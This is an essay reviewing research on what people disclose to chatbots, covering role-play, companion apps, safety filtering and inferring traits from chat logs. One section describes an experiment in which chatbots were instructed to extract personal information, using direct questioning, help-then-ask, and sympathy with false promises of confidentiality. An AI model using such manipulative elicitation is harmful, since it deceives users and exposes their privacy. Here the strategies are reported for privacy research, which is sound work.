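To protect personal information, the researchers had users agree not to mention names, addresses, emails or phone numbers, and let them untick a box to keep a conversation out of the shared data. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that software removed identifying details before crowdworkers saw the messages and before the researchers trained on them or released them. They do not say how many users broke the rule or how much the software missed.

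A safety classifier and a keyword list checked every message from users and BlenderBot 3 for harmful content. If either flagged a message, the bot changed the subject. It had prepared replies for talk of self-harm and for medical topics such as covid. Users could report a bad reply with a thumbs-down, and a banner warned them that the model had problems.

#### Hostile users

Crowdworkers who read early conversations rated 31% of the users' messages as bad, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all user messages. After the full launch, Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary.

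Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's replies in those conversations inappropriate, compared with 0.6% in the others. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since flagged replies from the chatbot also counted towards the 5%. But the researchers also think that hostile users goaded the chatbot.

The classifier was much less reliable with real users than with test data. It scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on four existing datasets but only 51 on the BlenderBot 3 conversations. The score combines how much unsafe content a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the same classifier had already screened those conversations, so any unsafe replies left in them were ones it had missed. Retraining on the new data raised the score to 98. LIGHT's classifier came from similar research on crowdworkers' messages, so it may have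 missed more in the game than its test results suggest.

Hostile users also tend to be hostile more than once. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, used this to clean up training data in which some people deliberately label offensive messages as safe. Their method trains a model on one part of the data to predict the labels in another part, then removes all examples from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. In a test where half the users were such "trolls", ordinary training gave an error rate of 31%. Removing individual suspicious messages cut it to 19%, and removing suspicious users as well cut it to 12%. The method did badly with trolls who sent only subtle abuse and labelled it all as safe.

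Filtering by user reduces privacy, because the operator must keep a record of which messages came from the same person. Outsiders cannot easily filter the public LIGHT dataset this way, since it contains only messages.

#### Did role-play make players behave better?

Xu and colleagues suggest that the game's design helped. They write that most LIGHT players behaved well when they were asked to play a character and scored for it, and that players rarely discussed the fact that they were talking to a bot. They had meant BlenderBot 3 to seem like a human character too, but suspect that its design didn't make this clear enough. They give no figures for LIGHT to compare with the 30%.

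They offer publicity as another explanation. BlenderBot 3 attracted a lot of press and social media attention, and after the launch many users wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. An earlier group, recruited through advertisements, was much less adversarial. LIGHT's players had also come through advertisements, so publicity could account for much of the difference between the two projects. However, the crowdworkers' ratings do not fit this explanation well. Crowdworkers rated about 13% of messages rude or inappropriate in the early conversations, which also followed a small advertising campaign, and 10% after the launch.

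The best indirect evidence that LIGHT players behaved better comes from training. Shuster and colleagues' model became slightly less accurate when they left out even the LIGHT dialogues with the lowest acting scores. When Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 on all its users' messages, however, the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated as good fell from about 83% to 79%. Toxic messages may be part of the reason. But a LIGHT player and the chatbot were both playing characters, so the chatbot could learn by imitating the player. BlenderBot 3's users often questioned it or told it what to do, and a chatbot that copies them gets worse even if they are polite.

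## Experiments on what makes people disclose to a chatbot

LIGHT's players all had characters, so their messages cannot show what they would have revealed as themselves. Experiments that randomly assign people to different conversations separate causes better. Most change something about the chatbot, such as its questions, manner or face, and only a few change who the user speaks as.

### Chatbots that ask for personal details

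Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested chatbots they had instructed to collect personal information. They recruited 502 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each to one of 12 chatbots, one for each combination of four strategies and three language models. Participants could talk about anything, and at first knew only that the researchers were interested in their experience. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

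Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers. Its results closely matched those of a researcher who coded 60 of the conversations by hand. The paper charts the amounts without giving averages, but their ranking is clear.

| Chatbot | Strategy | Details disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | People with confirmed false details |
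|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chats normally, with no instruction to collect anything | Close to none | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Asks openly for personal details | Most, about the same as user-benefit | High | 16 |
| User-benefit | Helps with the user's request, then asks | Most, about the same as direct | High | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Helps and asks, but adds sympathy, stories about other people and promises of confidentiality | In between | Lowest of the three that ask | 4 |

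For the last column, the researchers sampled participants who admitted giving false details and checked what they could, mainly against Prolific profiles. They confirmed 40 cases.

Disclosure differed most between the chatbots that asked for personal details and the benign chatbot, which mostly didn't. In 85% of its conversations, the benign chatbot rarely asked, and people seldom volunteered personal details. A low count of such details in a role-play game might therefore mean only that the chatbot never asked for any.

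People considered the direct and user-benefit chatbots riskier but still told them the most. The most common details were age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Health conditions and income came up less often. Some people gave false answers because they felt at risk. One participant wrote, "My name is Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)", and another asked the chatbot to call them Knight.

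These participants invented a simple character for themselves on their own, but they did so because they felt interrogated. Nobody openly gave the reciprocal chatbot a made-up name. This supports assigning characters, since a player who starts out as an innkeeper has a false name ready even if the chatbot is charming.

Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 other people an optional form that offered a more personal chat in return for their details. Only 24% entered anything, whereas more than 90% of those who talked to the information-seeking chatbots disclosed something. Only three people filled in every field, and all three gave false information. The two groups are not fully comparable, because the researchers recruited the form group separately and the form presented all its questions at once. The conversations also drew out details that a form would be unlikely to ask for. For example, someone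 who wanted honeymoon advice told a reciprocal chatbot that they had met their partner at 16 and that their mother was against the marriage.

The largest of the three models obtained more details than the two smaller ones, partly because it asked several questions in a row. Its conversation was also more natural. When a participant mentioned dancing with squirrels, it offered facts about squirrels and then asked who else lived there. Commercial chatbots are now far more capable than any of these models, so the experiment may understate how much they could obtain.

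### When the chatbot shares something first

Reciprocity is the tendency to answer a personal disclosure with one of your own. It matters for role-play because a chatbot has no private life to share, but a character can have one. If the merchant in the game mentions that his father left him nothing, the innkeeper from Whitby has an obvious opportunity to talk about her brother and the mill.

According to the review of earlier work in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026), users disclosed more to chatbots that disclosed something first, but the benefits depended on whether the chatbot's disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate.

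Zhan and colleagues' experiment supports reciprocity less strongly than its general conclusion suggests. The reciprocal chatbot followed the same plan as the user-benefit one, with the friendly additions. It asked for personal details about as often but collected fewer. Participants were more honest with it, however, since far fewer of the confirmed liars had talked to it. They also trusted it as much as the benign chatbot, and one said it was like "chatting with a friend on a messaging app".

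The count may also miss some of the effect of reciprocity. A long account of a parent's illness could contain fewer countable details than one line giving an age, a city and a job, though it reveals much more. The reciprocal strategy combined several techniques, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Participants liked the sympathy. The stories of similar experiences were the closest thing to reciprocity in the strict sense, but a few participants found them "inauthentic".

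Oh and colleagues gave the chatbot a more detailed past. Their system asked users about a work-related worry, then wrote five characters who had been through something similar. For a computer science student worried about finding a job, one character might be a 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to get into AI research. The researchers randomly assigned 210 people to this chatbot, to one with no character, or to one that made only general remarks such as "I've felt that too". They analysed results for 170 of the participants.

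The tailored character improved rapport, especially the feeling that the conversation was personally relevant, and people found it more engaging. The researchers didn't measure whether people disclosed more to it. But users have to share personal information before the character appears, because the system keeps asking questions until it has enough information to write one.

### Acted scenarios

A chatbot that shares feelings can also make people less willing to disclose. *Designing Mental Health Chatbots* (Shan, 2025), a bachelor's thesis with 94 participants, compared three chatbots. One disclosed nothing about itself, another offered facts, such as having seen many students overwhelmed by exams, and the third claimed to have felt overwhelmed itself. The three did not differ significantly in trust, comfort or overall willingness to disclose, but willingness fell more among people who had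 talked to the emotional chatbot than among the others.

However, Shan asked the participants to play a student under academic and emotional stress and told them not to share real details. They rated how willing they would be to discuss their fears, habits and relationships, and the program then showed a reply written in advance to match the rating.

This was a sensible way to protect participants in a study of mental health, and it went further than LIGHT because they never typed a confession. But it also limits what the results show about disclosing real secrets. A person deciding whether an imaginary student should mention a panic attack risks nothing by saying yes. The ratings may reflect what participants thought a stressed student would do, or how convincing they found the chatbot, rather than whether they would tell a company about their own panic attacks.

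### A human partner, name or face

Giving a model a character usually makes it seem more like a person, with a name and often a picture. People might tell a humanlike chatbot more, or they might fear being judged and say less.

*Digital Confessions* (2024) describes an experiment in which 286 people disclosed something to a human or a chatbot. The human or chatbot showed either low or high empathy. Participants feared judgement less from the chatbot but trusted the human more. They rated their disclosures to each as equally intimate, perhaps because the two effects cancelled out. The only factor that directly affected intimacy was how anonymous people felt. These are participants' own ratings, and someone who feels they have been very open may have said little that an outsider would find revealing.

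Some experiments change only what people believe about their partner. Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* describes one in which everyone talked to a human, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot. The researchers used humans because the chatbots of the time could not respond well to emotional disclosures.

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues in which 22 participants each talked to two identical chatbots about health, work, social life and personal goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots.

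The study is small, and the participants may have been trying to do what they thought the researchers wanted. Its result fits Mallory's view that people can confide in a chatbot they know is make-believe. But the result was mixed, since people expressed stronger emotions to D12 and rated it slightly friendlier.

The evidence on faces is weaker. Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023), in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, randomly assigned 178 people to a chatbot with a stylised photo of a woman, one with a picture of a robot, or one with no picture. All three asked the same questions, including four open ones about what people liked doing with friends or family, what they disliked most about their looks, what they feared most, and why they loved someone. The researchers rated the depth of the answers and counted the words.

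The researchers had expected people to tell the woman less, because earlier studies had found that a human face inhibits disclosure. But people wrote longer and more revealing answers to her when she asked about their greatest fear. Answers to the other three questions did not differ. With four questions, two measures and three pairs of chatbots, there were up to 24 comparisons, and about one should look significant by chance. The result for fear is therefore worth repeating before anyone designs a chatbot around it.

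People also told the woman that they had more often given up their seat to a stranger. They may have said this to make a good impression on something with a human face, rather than because they were being more open.

### Avatars like and unlike their users

All these experiments changed the chatbot, and none gave users a character to play. Studies of avatars, the figures that represent people in virtual worlds, come closer to testing the effect of having a character, but their participants talked to other people rather than to chatbots.

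Hooi and Cho (2014), in *Avatar-driven self-disclosure*, surveyed 209 users of Second Life, a virtual world where people design their own avatars. People who resembled their avatars in appearance also tended to feel that they were alike in other ways. Those who felt alike were more aware of themselves and more inclined to experience the avatar as their real self, a feeling called self-presence, which was linked to more disclosure. But they also felt easier to identify, which was linked to less. Because this was a survey, it cannot establish that the avatar caused either effect. For example, people who like to talk about themselves may choose avatars that look like them.

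In a related experiment, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Self-Disclosure in Metaverse-based Mental Healthcare*) randomly assigned 62 people to make either an avatar that looked like them or an idealised one, which could be a fantasy creature. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets to do relaxation exercises in a virtual yoga studio and then talk about their wellbeing with an instructor, who was one of the researchers. Afterwards they rated how willing they would be to give personal health information to health professionals in virtual worlds.

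People who scored one standard deviation higher on self-presence scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on willingness to disclose, with the other factors in the model held constant. The equivalent figure for perceived anonymity was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

Xie and colleagues assigned the avatars at random, but these figures come from comparing participants' questionnaire answers with one another. An enthusiastic person might report both a strong sense of presence and a willingness to disclose, without one causing the other. Resemblance to the avatar had almost no overall correlation with willingness to disclose (0.09).

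The result for anonymity conflicts with *Digital Confessions*, in which anonymity was the only factor with a direct effect. Xie and colleagues suggest that anonymity matters less in a private conversation with a professional, because no peers are watching and people already trust the professional. The absence of peers does not explain the difference well, since participants in *Digital Confessions* also had a single partner. With 62 participants, Xie and colleagues could have missed a modest effect. Their questions about anonymity also suited the study poorly, because they were about blending in unnoticed among other avatars, and the only other avatar in the studio belonged to the woman running the study.

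The two avatar studies suggest opposing effects on disclosure when users play someone unlike themselves. A player who appears as a goblin should feel harder to identify, which may encourage her to talk, but also less present in the scene, which may discourage her. How much she would like to be the character also matters. Xie and colleagues found that people who admired their avatars felt both more present and more anonymous, so a player who gives herself an ideal self might feel both safely hidden and deeply involved, which would encourage her to disclose.

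If the avatar findings carry over to text, players should disclose less about their private lives when they are assigned a character few people would envy, such as LIGHT's badly paid and lonely gravedigger, than when they play a heroine they designed and would love to be. This is a guess, because nobody in either study played a written character with its own history.

### Speaking as someone else

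*Alter egos alter engagement* (You, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to a test of role-play for users. The researchers randomly assigned 96 students at the University of Florida to talk to a chatbot about mental wellbeing, either as themselves or as somebody they knew who might benefit from such a conversation. The second group first described this person's background, personality, worries and goals, then practised answering as them.

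The chatbot asked everyone the same nine open questions, such as what was troubling them and what had helped before, and responded sympathetically to each answer. Because of technical errors, the researchers had transcripts for only 55 students, 26 of whom had spoken as someone else.

The typical student among those 26 averaged 20 words per answer, compared with 10 for students who spoke as themselves. Coders who did not know which group an answer came from rated 38% of the 26 students' answers as highly revealing of thoughts, compared with 23% in the other group. For personal information, the figures were 34% and 26%. Hardly any answers in either group expressed feelings.

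This supports the idea that people speak more freely when they play a character, which Suler's theory of online disinhibition also predicts. But the coders measured how much the character revealed, not how much the student revealed about themselves. You and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because users could reflect on a problem while giving an AI system less sensitive information about themselves.

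Other people's privacy may suffer instead, because the characters in this experiment were students' real friends and relatives. Someone who knew the student might recognise them even under an alias.

The student's own life can also come through. One answer in the study reads as if a parent wrote it about a boy who used to love spending time with them, adding that "now it just seems like he hates me". The participants were 22 years old on average. If a student wrote this while playing their own mother or father, the boy may well have been the student or a brother. You et al. also note that people tend to project their own traits onto those whose perspective they take.

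A fictional character might have a different effect. The students had years of knowledge to draw on, which may be why they had so much to say. A LIGHT player had only a few sentences about the gravedigger and would have to invent the rest or borrow it from real life. The experiment by You and colleagues can't show whether players would invent details or borrow them.

### Intentions, confessions and identifying details

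People do not always disclose what they say they would. Xie and colleagues recorded only intentions, and did not analyse the wellbeing conversations, to protect participants' privacy. Their results could be accurate about willingness and still fail to predict what anyone would tell a therapist. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, people disclosed the most to the chatbots they trusted least, so using a trust survey to predict disclosure would have ranked the chatbots in nearly the reverse order.

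Even when researchers read what people wrote, they may measure confessions rather than identifying details. Stock and colleagues and You and colleagues both rated how revealing answers were, but did not count details that could identify the writer. Only Zhan and colleagues counted such details, and none of their chatbots gave the user a character to play. The distinction matters because playing a character seems a much better way to withhold a name than a fear.

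The two kinds of information are also hard to separate in a long conversation. Zhan and colleagues had permission to publish their anonymised transcripts but decided against it, because they could replace an address with a placeholder but not disguise a life story. In their invented example, someone finished a PhD in 2015, became an assistant professor in 2018, started a popular online course in 2020 and moved to a company in 2023. The dates and jobs might be enough to find this person on LinkedIn.

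No known experiment has randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot as themselves or as a fictional character, then counted the real details they disclosed. Existing studies suggest how to run one. Researchers could recruit people whose age, country and job they already know, as Zhan and colleagues did, and check whether those details appear in the conversations. For private details they don't already know, they could ask participants afterwards which of the character's statements were also true of them.

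The chatbot would have to ask personal questions, since otherwise both groups might disclose almost nothing and role-play would appear to make no difference. It would also help to give the model a character in half of the conversations in each group. Researchers could then separate the effect of the player's character from the effect of the model's. A player might say less about herself because she is playing an innkeeper, or more because the model is playing a merchant who has just told her about his father.

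## What chat logs, surveys and interviews show about role-play users

In most of these experiments, people talked to a chatbot once, at a researcher's request. People who role-play by choice may continue for months and write about whatever they like. Researchers can see from their chat logs what they reveal without an assigned task, and can use surveys and interviews to learn what they meant and which details they made up.

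### Names in stories and role-play

*Trust No Bot* was an early large study of what people reveal in real conversations with chatbots. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, one per IP address, so that a few heavy users would not dominate the results. They used GPT-4 to label each conversation by task, such as translation, story-writing or back-and-forth role-play, and by any sensitive topics in it. The researchers checked 20 conversations for each task by hand and agreed with the label 89% of the time on average.

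They then ran a commercial PII detector on the conversations. It flagged PII in more than 70% of the users' queries, even though WildChat's creators had already cleaned the data. Almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive topic outside the usual definition of PII, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Names of people and organisations made up most of the PII, and people's names were especially common in stories and role-play. Erotic content and fan fiction were also common in role-play.

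These figures may not count against the prediction that people in character will keep PII to themselves, because a detector can recognise that a word is a name but cannot identify whose it is. One user asked for erotic fiction about a Polish director at a multinational AI firm who moves into the flat below a man called James. (The researchers changed the names before publishing the example.) The director may be imaginary, or she may be the user's new neighbour, whose colleagues might recognise her from the story. A better detector would not help, because the words would be the same in either case.

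The 70% is therefore not a count of real people exposed, since it includes characters from games and television. Some of the detector's other finds were fragments of programming code that it mistook for web addresses. It was more reliable on the rarer types of information: when the researchers looked through the email addresses, street addresses and IP addresses, almost all the labels were correct and many of the details belonged to real people.

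The detector also misses a lot. One request for erotic prose, with nude bathing and a vegetable garden, contains no name or number for it to find, and the user never writes "I like". The request is still decent evidence of the user's tastes, and many people would be embarrassed if their family saw them make one like it.

GPT-4's "role-playing" label covered more than fiction. In the paper's example, a user preparing for an oral English test wanted a practice partner and would presumably have spoken as themselves. The study doesn't compare users who played characters with users who didn't.

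WildChat's users were also unusual. They got free access to GPT models without an account, in return for letting researchers share their chats. The researchers suspect that some users came to hide activity that might have got them banned by OpenAI, such as generating erotic stories. That would make sensitive topics more common in WildChat than elsewhere. When the researchers dropped the limit of one conversation per IP address, story-writing became the most common task, so a fairly small number of people must have written a great many stories.

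### Donated chat histories

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that people may behave differently when they know researchers will see their chats. They therefore asked 300 people in the United States and four European countries to donate their existing ChatGPT histories. Most of these conversations would have taken place before the donors heard of the study. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain 825,000 turns, each a message and its reply. WildChat provides little evidence about such long-term use, since nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation.

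GPT-4o labelled the turns for personal data and for how the user treated ChatGPT. By mid-2025 most participants had revealed personal data, and over time they revealed it more often and in more categories. More of them also came to treat ChatGPT as a companion, and those conversations grew longer.

Treating ChatGPT as a companion is different from giving it a character, and even more different from playing a character oneself. But companion services aim to create this kind of relationship, so their users may well reveal more about themselves than people who only want help with a spreadsheet.

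Donated chat histories from other countries also contain a lot of personal information. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected 1.24 million messages that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had sent to ChatGPT, and found personal information in 34.5% of the messages. The typical donor had revealed personal information within the first 14% of their history.

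Survey results are more reassuring. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey by Zufferey and colleagues, in which 277 chatbot users rated how often they shared various kinds of information. Most kinds scored low. Users said they often shared details of their job or education, but rarely their religion or political views.

Some of the difference may come from forgetfulness or embarrassment. Karnam and colleagues warn that people under-report their use of AI in surveys because they want to make a good impression. But both findings could also be accurate. Someone who has mentioned their religion in ten of 2,000 messages can honestly answer "rarely", even though the operator could learn their religion from any one of those ten.

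### Insincere confessions to Luda Lee

ChatGPT's users mostly speak as themselves to an assistant, while users of the Korean chatbot Luda Lee talked to a character, a friendly woman. Critics accused Luda's maker of exposing personal information. *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines 639 screenshots of conversations with Luda that users posted on a fan forum in the first eight days of January 2021.

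About 46% of the screenshots contained self-disclosure, but the researchers defined it broadly. They counted positive feelings or opinions, including flirting with Luda (23% of screenshots), and negative ones, including insulting her (13%). Only 10% contained objective information about the user, such as where they were or what they were doing. In one example, a user told Luda that they would soon be leaving work, which reveals little about who they are.

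The researchers couldn't ask users whether they meant what they wrote, so they counted a statement as disclosure whether or not it was true. But they could compare each conversation with the title the user gave the post. In one screenshot, a user tells a tearful Luda to cry as much as she wants and promises to stay with her, while in the title the user boasts of having just had sex.

The researchers called such users "double-faced". They found 104 double-faced posts and 49 in which the user seemed sincerely fond of Luda, though they agreed less about this label than about any other. *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (2022), their companion paper on the same conversations, adds that users found creative ways to game the chatbot without penalty.

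The double-faced users were in effect playing a devoted boyfriend, although nobody had assigned them the role. Someone who read only the chat would have taken the devotion for self-disclosure, which supports the idea that role-play leaves some doubt about what is true of the player. Forum posts are poor evidence of how often this happens, because people choose their funniest or most shocking exchanges to share, and someone who had told Luda about a bereavement might well have kept it private.

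### What Character.AI users disclose

Character.AI offers a better view of long-term role-play. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) analyses Reddit posts and 2,468 character descriptions that users wrote for the service, and finds two main uses. In intimate role-play, the user wants a romantic, sexual or emotional connection with a character. In narrative exploration, the user wants to develop a story in a fictional setting. A user can want both at once.

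Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them also donated chats. The donated chats contained 464,687 messages across 4,664 sessions, or about 100 messages per session, compared with 12 in LIGHT's mini-games.

In the survey, 12% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words. The donated chats suggest that companionship is even more common, since 93% of donors had at least one companionship conversation. A survey that asks only for people's main reason would therefore miss most companionship use.

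Emotional and social support, which included talk about personal problems and health, came up in 80% of the sessions and romantic role-play in 68%, so at least 48% must have contained both. If Shuster and colleagues are right, we would expect fiction and talk about personal troubles to be separate, unless the troubles belonged to the characters.

#### What counted as high disclosure

The researchers measured self-disclosure in two ways. In the survey, seven questions asked how comfortable people felt about sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots. For the donated chats, a language model sorted messages into three levels:

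- **High.** The message contains personal, sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content.
- **Low.** The message mentions the user but nothing sensitive.
- **None.** The message doesn't mention the user.

Of the high-disclosure conversations, 61% involved emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. Some users described long-term mental illness that they connected with childhood trauma. One, apparently describing a real childhood, recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". Low-disclosure conversations covered topics such as philosophy and work stress.

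Hardly any of this is PII, so neither a filter nor a rule against giving names and addresses would have kept it out.

The three levels of disclosure include no category for messages written in character. If a user plays a soldier who wants to die, the model might well label this high disclosure, which would be right only if the user felt the same. Human annotators agreed with the model's labels 92% of the time, but they saw only the same text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some companion-like exchanges are part of a story, but none of their measures records whether the donor was playing a character.

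#### Disclosure and well-being

Zhang and colleagues also asked about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging, and combined the answers into a well-being score. Users who mainly wanted companionship scored lower than the others.

The link between willingness to disclose and well-being depended on why people used the service. Among those who mainly wanted companionship, a one-standard-deviation increase in willingness to disclose was associated with a well-being score 0.30 lower, compared with 0.08 higher among those with another main purpose.

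The second figure rests on about 130 people, and the pattern depends on how the researchers identify companionship. When they used people's own descriptions of their relationship instead of their stated main purpose, the difference between the two groups shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They could not fit an equivalent model to the donated chats. The link between disclosure and low well-being is therefore fairly tentative, and whether one causes the other is a separate question.

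The donors also chose which chats to share. They received $20 and had to install a browser extension, which probably favoured people comfortable with technology. People with the most embarrassing chats may have declined to take part or left those chats out, so the true level of disclosure could be higher.

### False names and other rules

Chat logs record what people typed but not what they decided to leave out. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 adults about what they left out. Most used Replika, a companion app where users talk to a single AI friend, and others used services such as Character.AI.

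Chiu and Foote distinguish privacy towards the AI from privacy towards the company that runs it. Participants worried little about the AI, since it doesn't know their friends and can't gossip. Several trusted the company less, and their rules were mostly about keeping their identity from it:

- Four used false names.
- Four avoided sharing photos.
- Two withheld their full names, and two mentioned withholding government identifiers such as social security numbers.
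- One signed up with a separate email address, and two avoided usernames that contained their real name or date of birth.

Using a false name was the closest these participants came to playing a character. It was their own idea, as it was for the people in Zhan and colleagues' experiment who told a chatbot that asked for personal details to call them something else. Chiu and Foote describe only false names, not invented lives. Like the innkeeper's name, a false name hid a direct identifier and little else. One of the four participants who used one also told the AI about their own health and events in the lives of family and friends. Another was comfortable sharing photos, which can identify someone far more reliably than a first name.

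The rules also depended on what people believed could identify them. One participant was happy to share any text because "it's not like that can really be traced back to me", but withheld photos because a face could be traced. Text can identify people too. If someone published the innkeeper's story, people in Whitby could identify the person behind it.

Participants found it hard to keep to their limits as they grew closer to the AI. One said the chatbot's friendly manner made it easy to overshare by mistake. Several worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would collect too much. To them, losing the conversations would mean losing the relationship, so someone who feels this way has little reason to delete a chat.

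#### Fiction as a way to talk about real events

Some users role-play because it helps them disclose painful experiences. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who approaches such experiences through fictional scenarios because "the distance makes them easier to process". The user can describe an event without saying that it happened to them, a benefit that drama therapists also seek. The chat may therefore contain a real event presented as fiction.

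One user in the same study sometimes remembers an event and can't tell whether it happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Shuster and colleagues assumed that what is true of the character is not true of the player. A player with this confusion can't reliably separate the two, and even a direct question from a researcher might not establish what really happened.

### Guessing traits from ordinary text

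People can reveal a lot about themselves without stating any personal fact. Someone who complains about half-term is probably a parent or a teacher, and probably in Britain. Language models have learned from huge amounts of text which words and topics tend to go with which people. An operator can therefore use a model to make such guesses about thousands of users with little effort, by giving it each person's messages and asking for their likely age, location or income.

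In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues warned that language models could infer personal attributes from what people write. At the time, researchers were more concerned about models repeating private details from their training data. Zaman and Garimella note that models had inferred such attributes from public Reddit profiles with high accuracy, but people may write differently to a chatbot in private.

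Zaman and Garimella therefore tested what a language model could infer from donated ChatGPT histories. They first used a language model to remove every message in which a donor stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, to guess three facts about each of 1,057 donors from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses on a scale where 1 is perfect, based on how many members of a group Llama found and how often it was right when it named that group.

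| Trait | Score | Main mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | Placed about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis elsewhere, often in the United States or Britain |
| Gender | 0.76 | Took half of the women for men |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | Never correctly identified anyone aged 45 or over |

The first 5% of a donor's history already contained most of the evidence for their country and gender. Stronger models now exist and would probably do better.

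The score for country may overstate how well the model can infer where a user is from. Many Brazilians presumably wrote in Portuguese, which would have made their country easy to guess. The paper's introduction describes removing names of people and places too, but according to its methods section, the researchers used that software only to count disclosures. If place names stayed in the text, a question about traffic in Lagos would have strongly suggested that the user was from Nigeria.

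The model also relied heavily on stereotypes. Its explanations show that it associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people. It could easily have labelled a Pakistani woman who wrote software and spoke excellent English as an American man. That mistake might protect her privacy, but it could harm her if an advertiser or a bank acted on it.

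These three traits are not enough to identify someone. Roughly 20 million people are Pakistani women aged 25 to 34, so knowing this about someone gives as much information as the answers to about 9 of the 33 yes-or-no questions needed to find one person in the world. Knowing that someone comes from Whitby is equivalent to 19 answers. Such guesses become dangerous when combined with everything else in a chat. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) notes that clues accumulate over a conversation, which makes it hard for users to foresee what they are revealing.

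For 212 of the Indian donors, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches and YouTube histories. Searches were better for guessing religion and income, while ChatGPT conversations were better for age, education and voting preference. Models can also guess at personality traits from free-form conversations with chatbots, according to research cited in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026).

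### Guessing who is playing the innkeeper

According to *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), earlier studies of inferring personal attributes from text mainly used collections of a person's own writing, such as social media posts, or looked at particular kinds of attribute. It's unclear how far their results apply to text that people write in character rather than as themselves.

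Playing a character should hide some of the clues that a model uses to infer personal information about a user. Three of the four stereotypes that Llama 3.3 relied on concern technology or contemporary interests, which a user playing a medieval innkeeper would have no occasion to discuss. That would leave only the fourth, fluent English. The model might also mistake the character's traits for the player's. A man who plays a milkmaid gives the model many reasons to guess that he is a woman, and a model that relies on stereotypes would probably be easy to mislead in this way.

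This protection would be strongest when the game assigns the character, because a player who always chooses to be a milkmaid may be revealing something by that choice.

Other clues about the user probably survive role-play. LIGHT's players kept writing "ur" and "dude" while playing knights and servants, and people may also keep their spelling, favourite phrases and message length. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) uses such habits to make a model imitate one real user of a role-play chatbot. The model is given a profile of how that person writes and behaves, without the plot, and instructions that treat these habits as fairly stable from one conversation to the next.

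If they are stable, an operator might recognise that the same person plays a pirate on one account and a nun on another. That would undermine the protection of using a separate account for each character. But the imitation was meant to evaluate chatbots, and it doesn't show that anyone could work out the user's age, income or home town.

Researchers could use Zaman and Garimella's method to test directly how much role-play reveals about the player. Donors could mark the conversations in which they had played a character, and a model could predict their traits from those alone. Researchers could then check the predictions against the donors' survey answers and compare them with predictions from the same people's ordinary conversations. They could also measure how often the model described the character instead of the player.

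### Whether characters cause disclosure

Companion use of ChatGPT and disclosure of personal data to it rose over the same period. Both may have risen for another reason, such as people turning to ChatGPT more often about their health, so the trend doesn't show that companionship leads people to disclose more. The labels might also explain part of the link, because GPT-4o classified the relationship from the conversation itself and could have taken talk of personal troubles as a sign of companionship.

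Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with fewer close friends and relatives were more willing to confide in chatbots. Here too, loneliness could lead someone to role-play, confide and feel unhappy without any of these three causing the others. The researchers surveyed users only once, so the results cannot show which came first.

Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, explain why even very large chat logs may not separate the effects of depth of disclosure, topic, length and the order of events. In real conversations, these tend to change together. For example, a user's tenth week with a character differs from the first in all four ways.

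Researchers had a model play the users so that they could keep the user's current message at the same level of intimacy while changing what the user had revealed earlier. Chatbots replied differently after a more revealing history, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of things. The difference often lasted for several messages after the user had gone back to small talk. In a real conversation, a confession might therefore change the chatbot's replies, and those replies might bring out the next confession. Even a complete log would not show how much the chatbot's character had contributed to what the user revealed.

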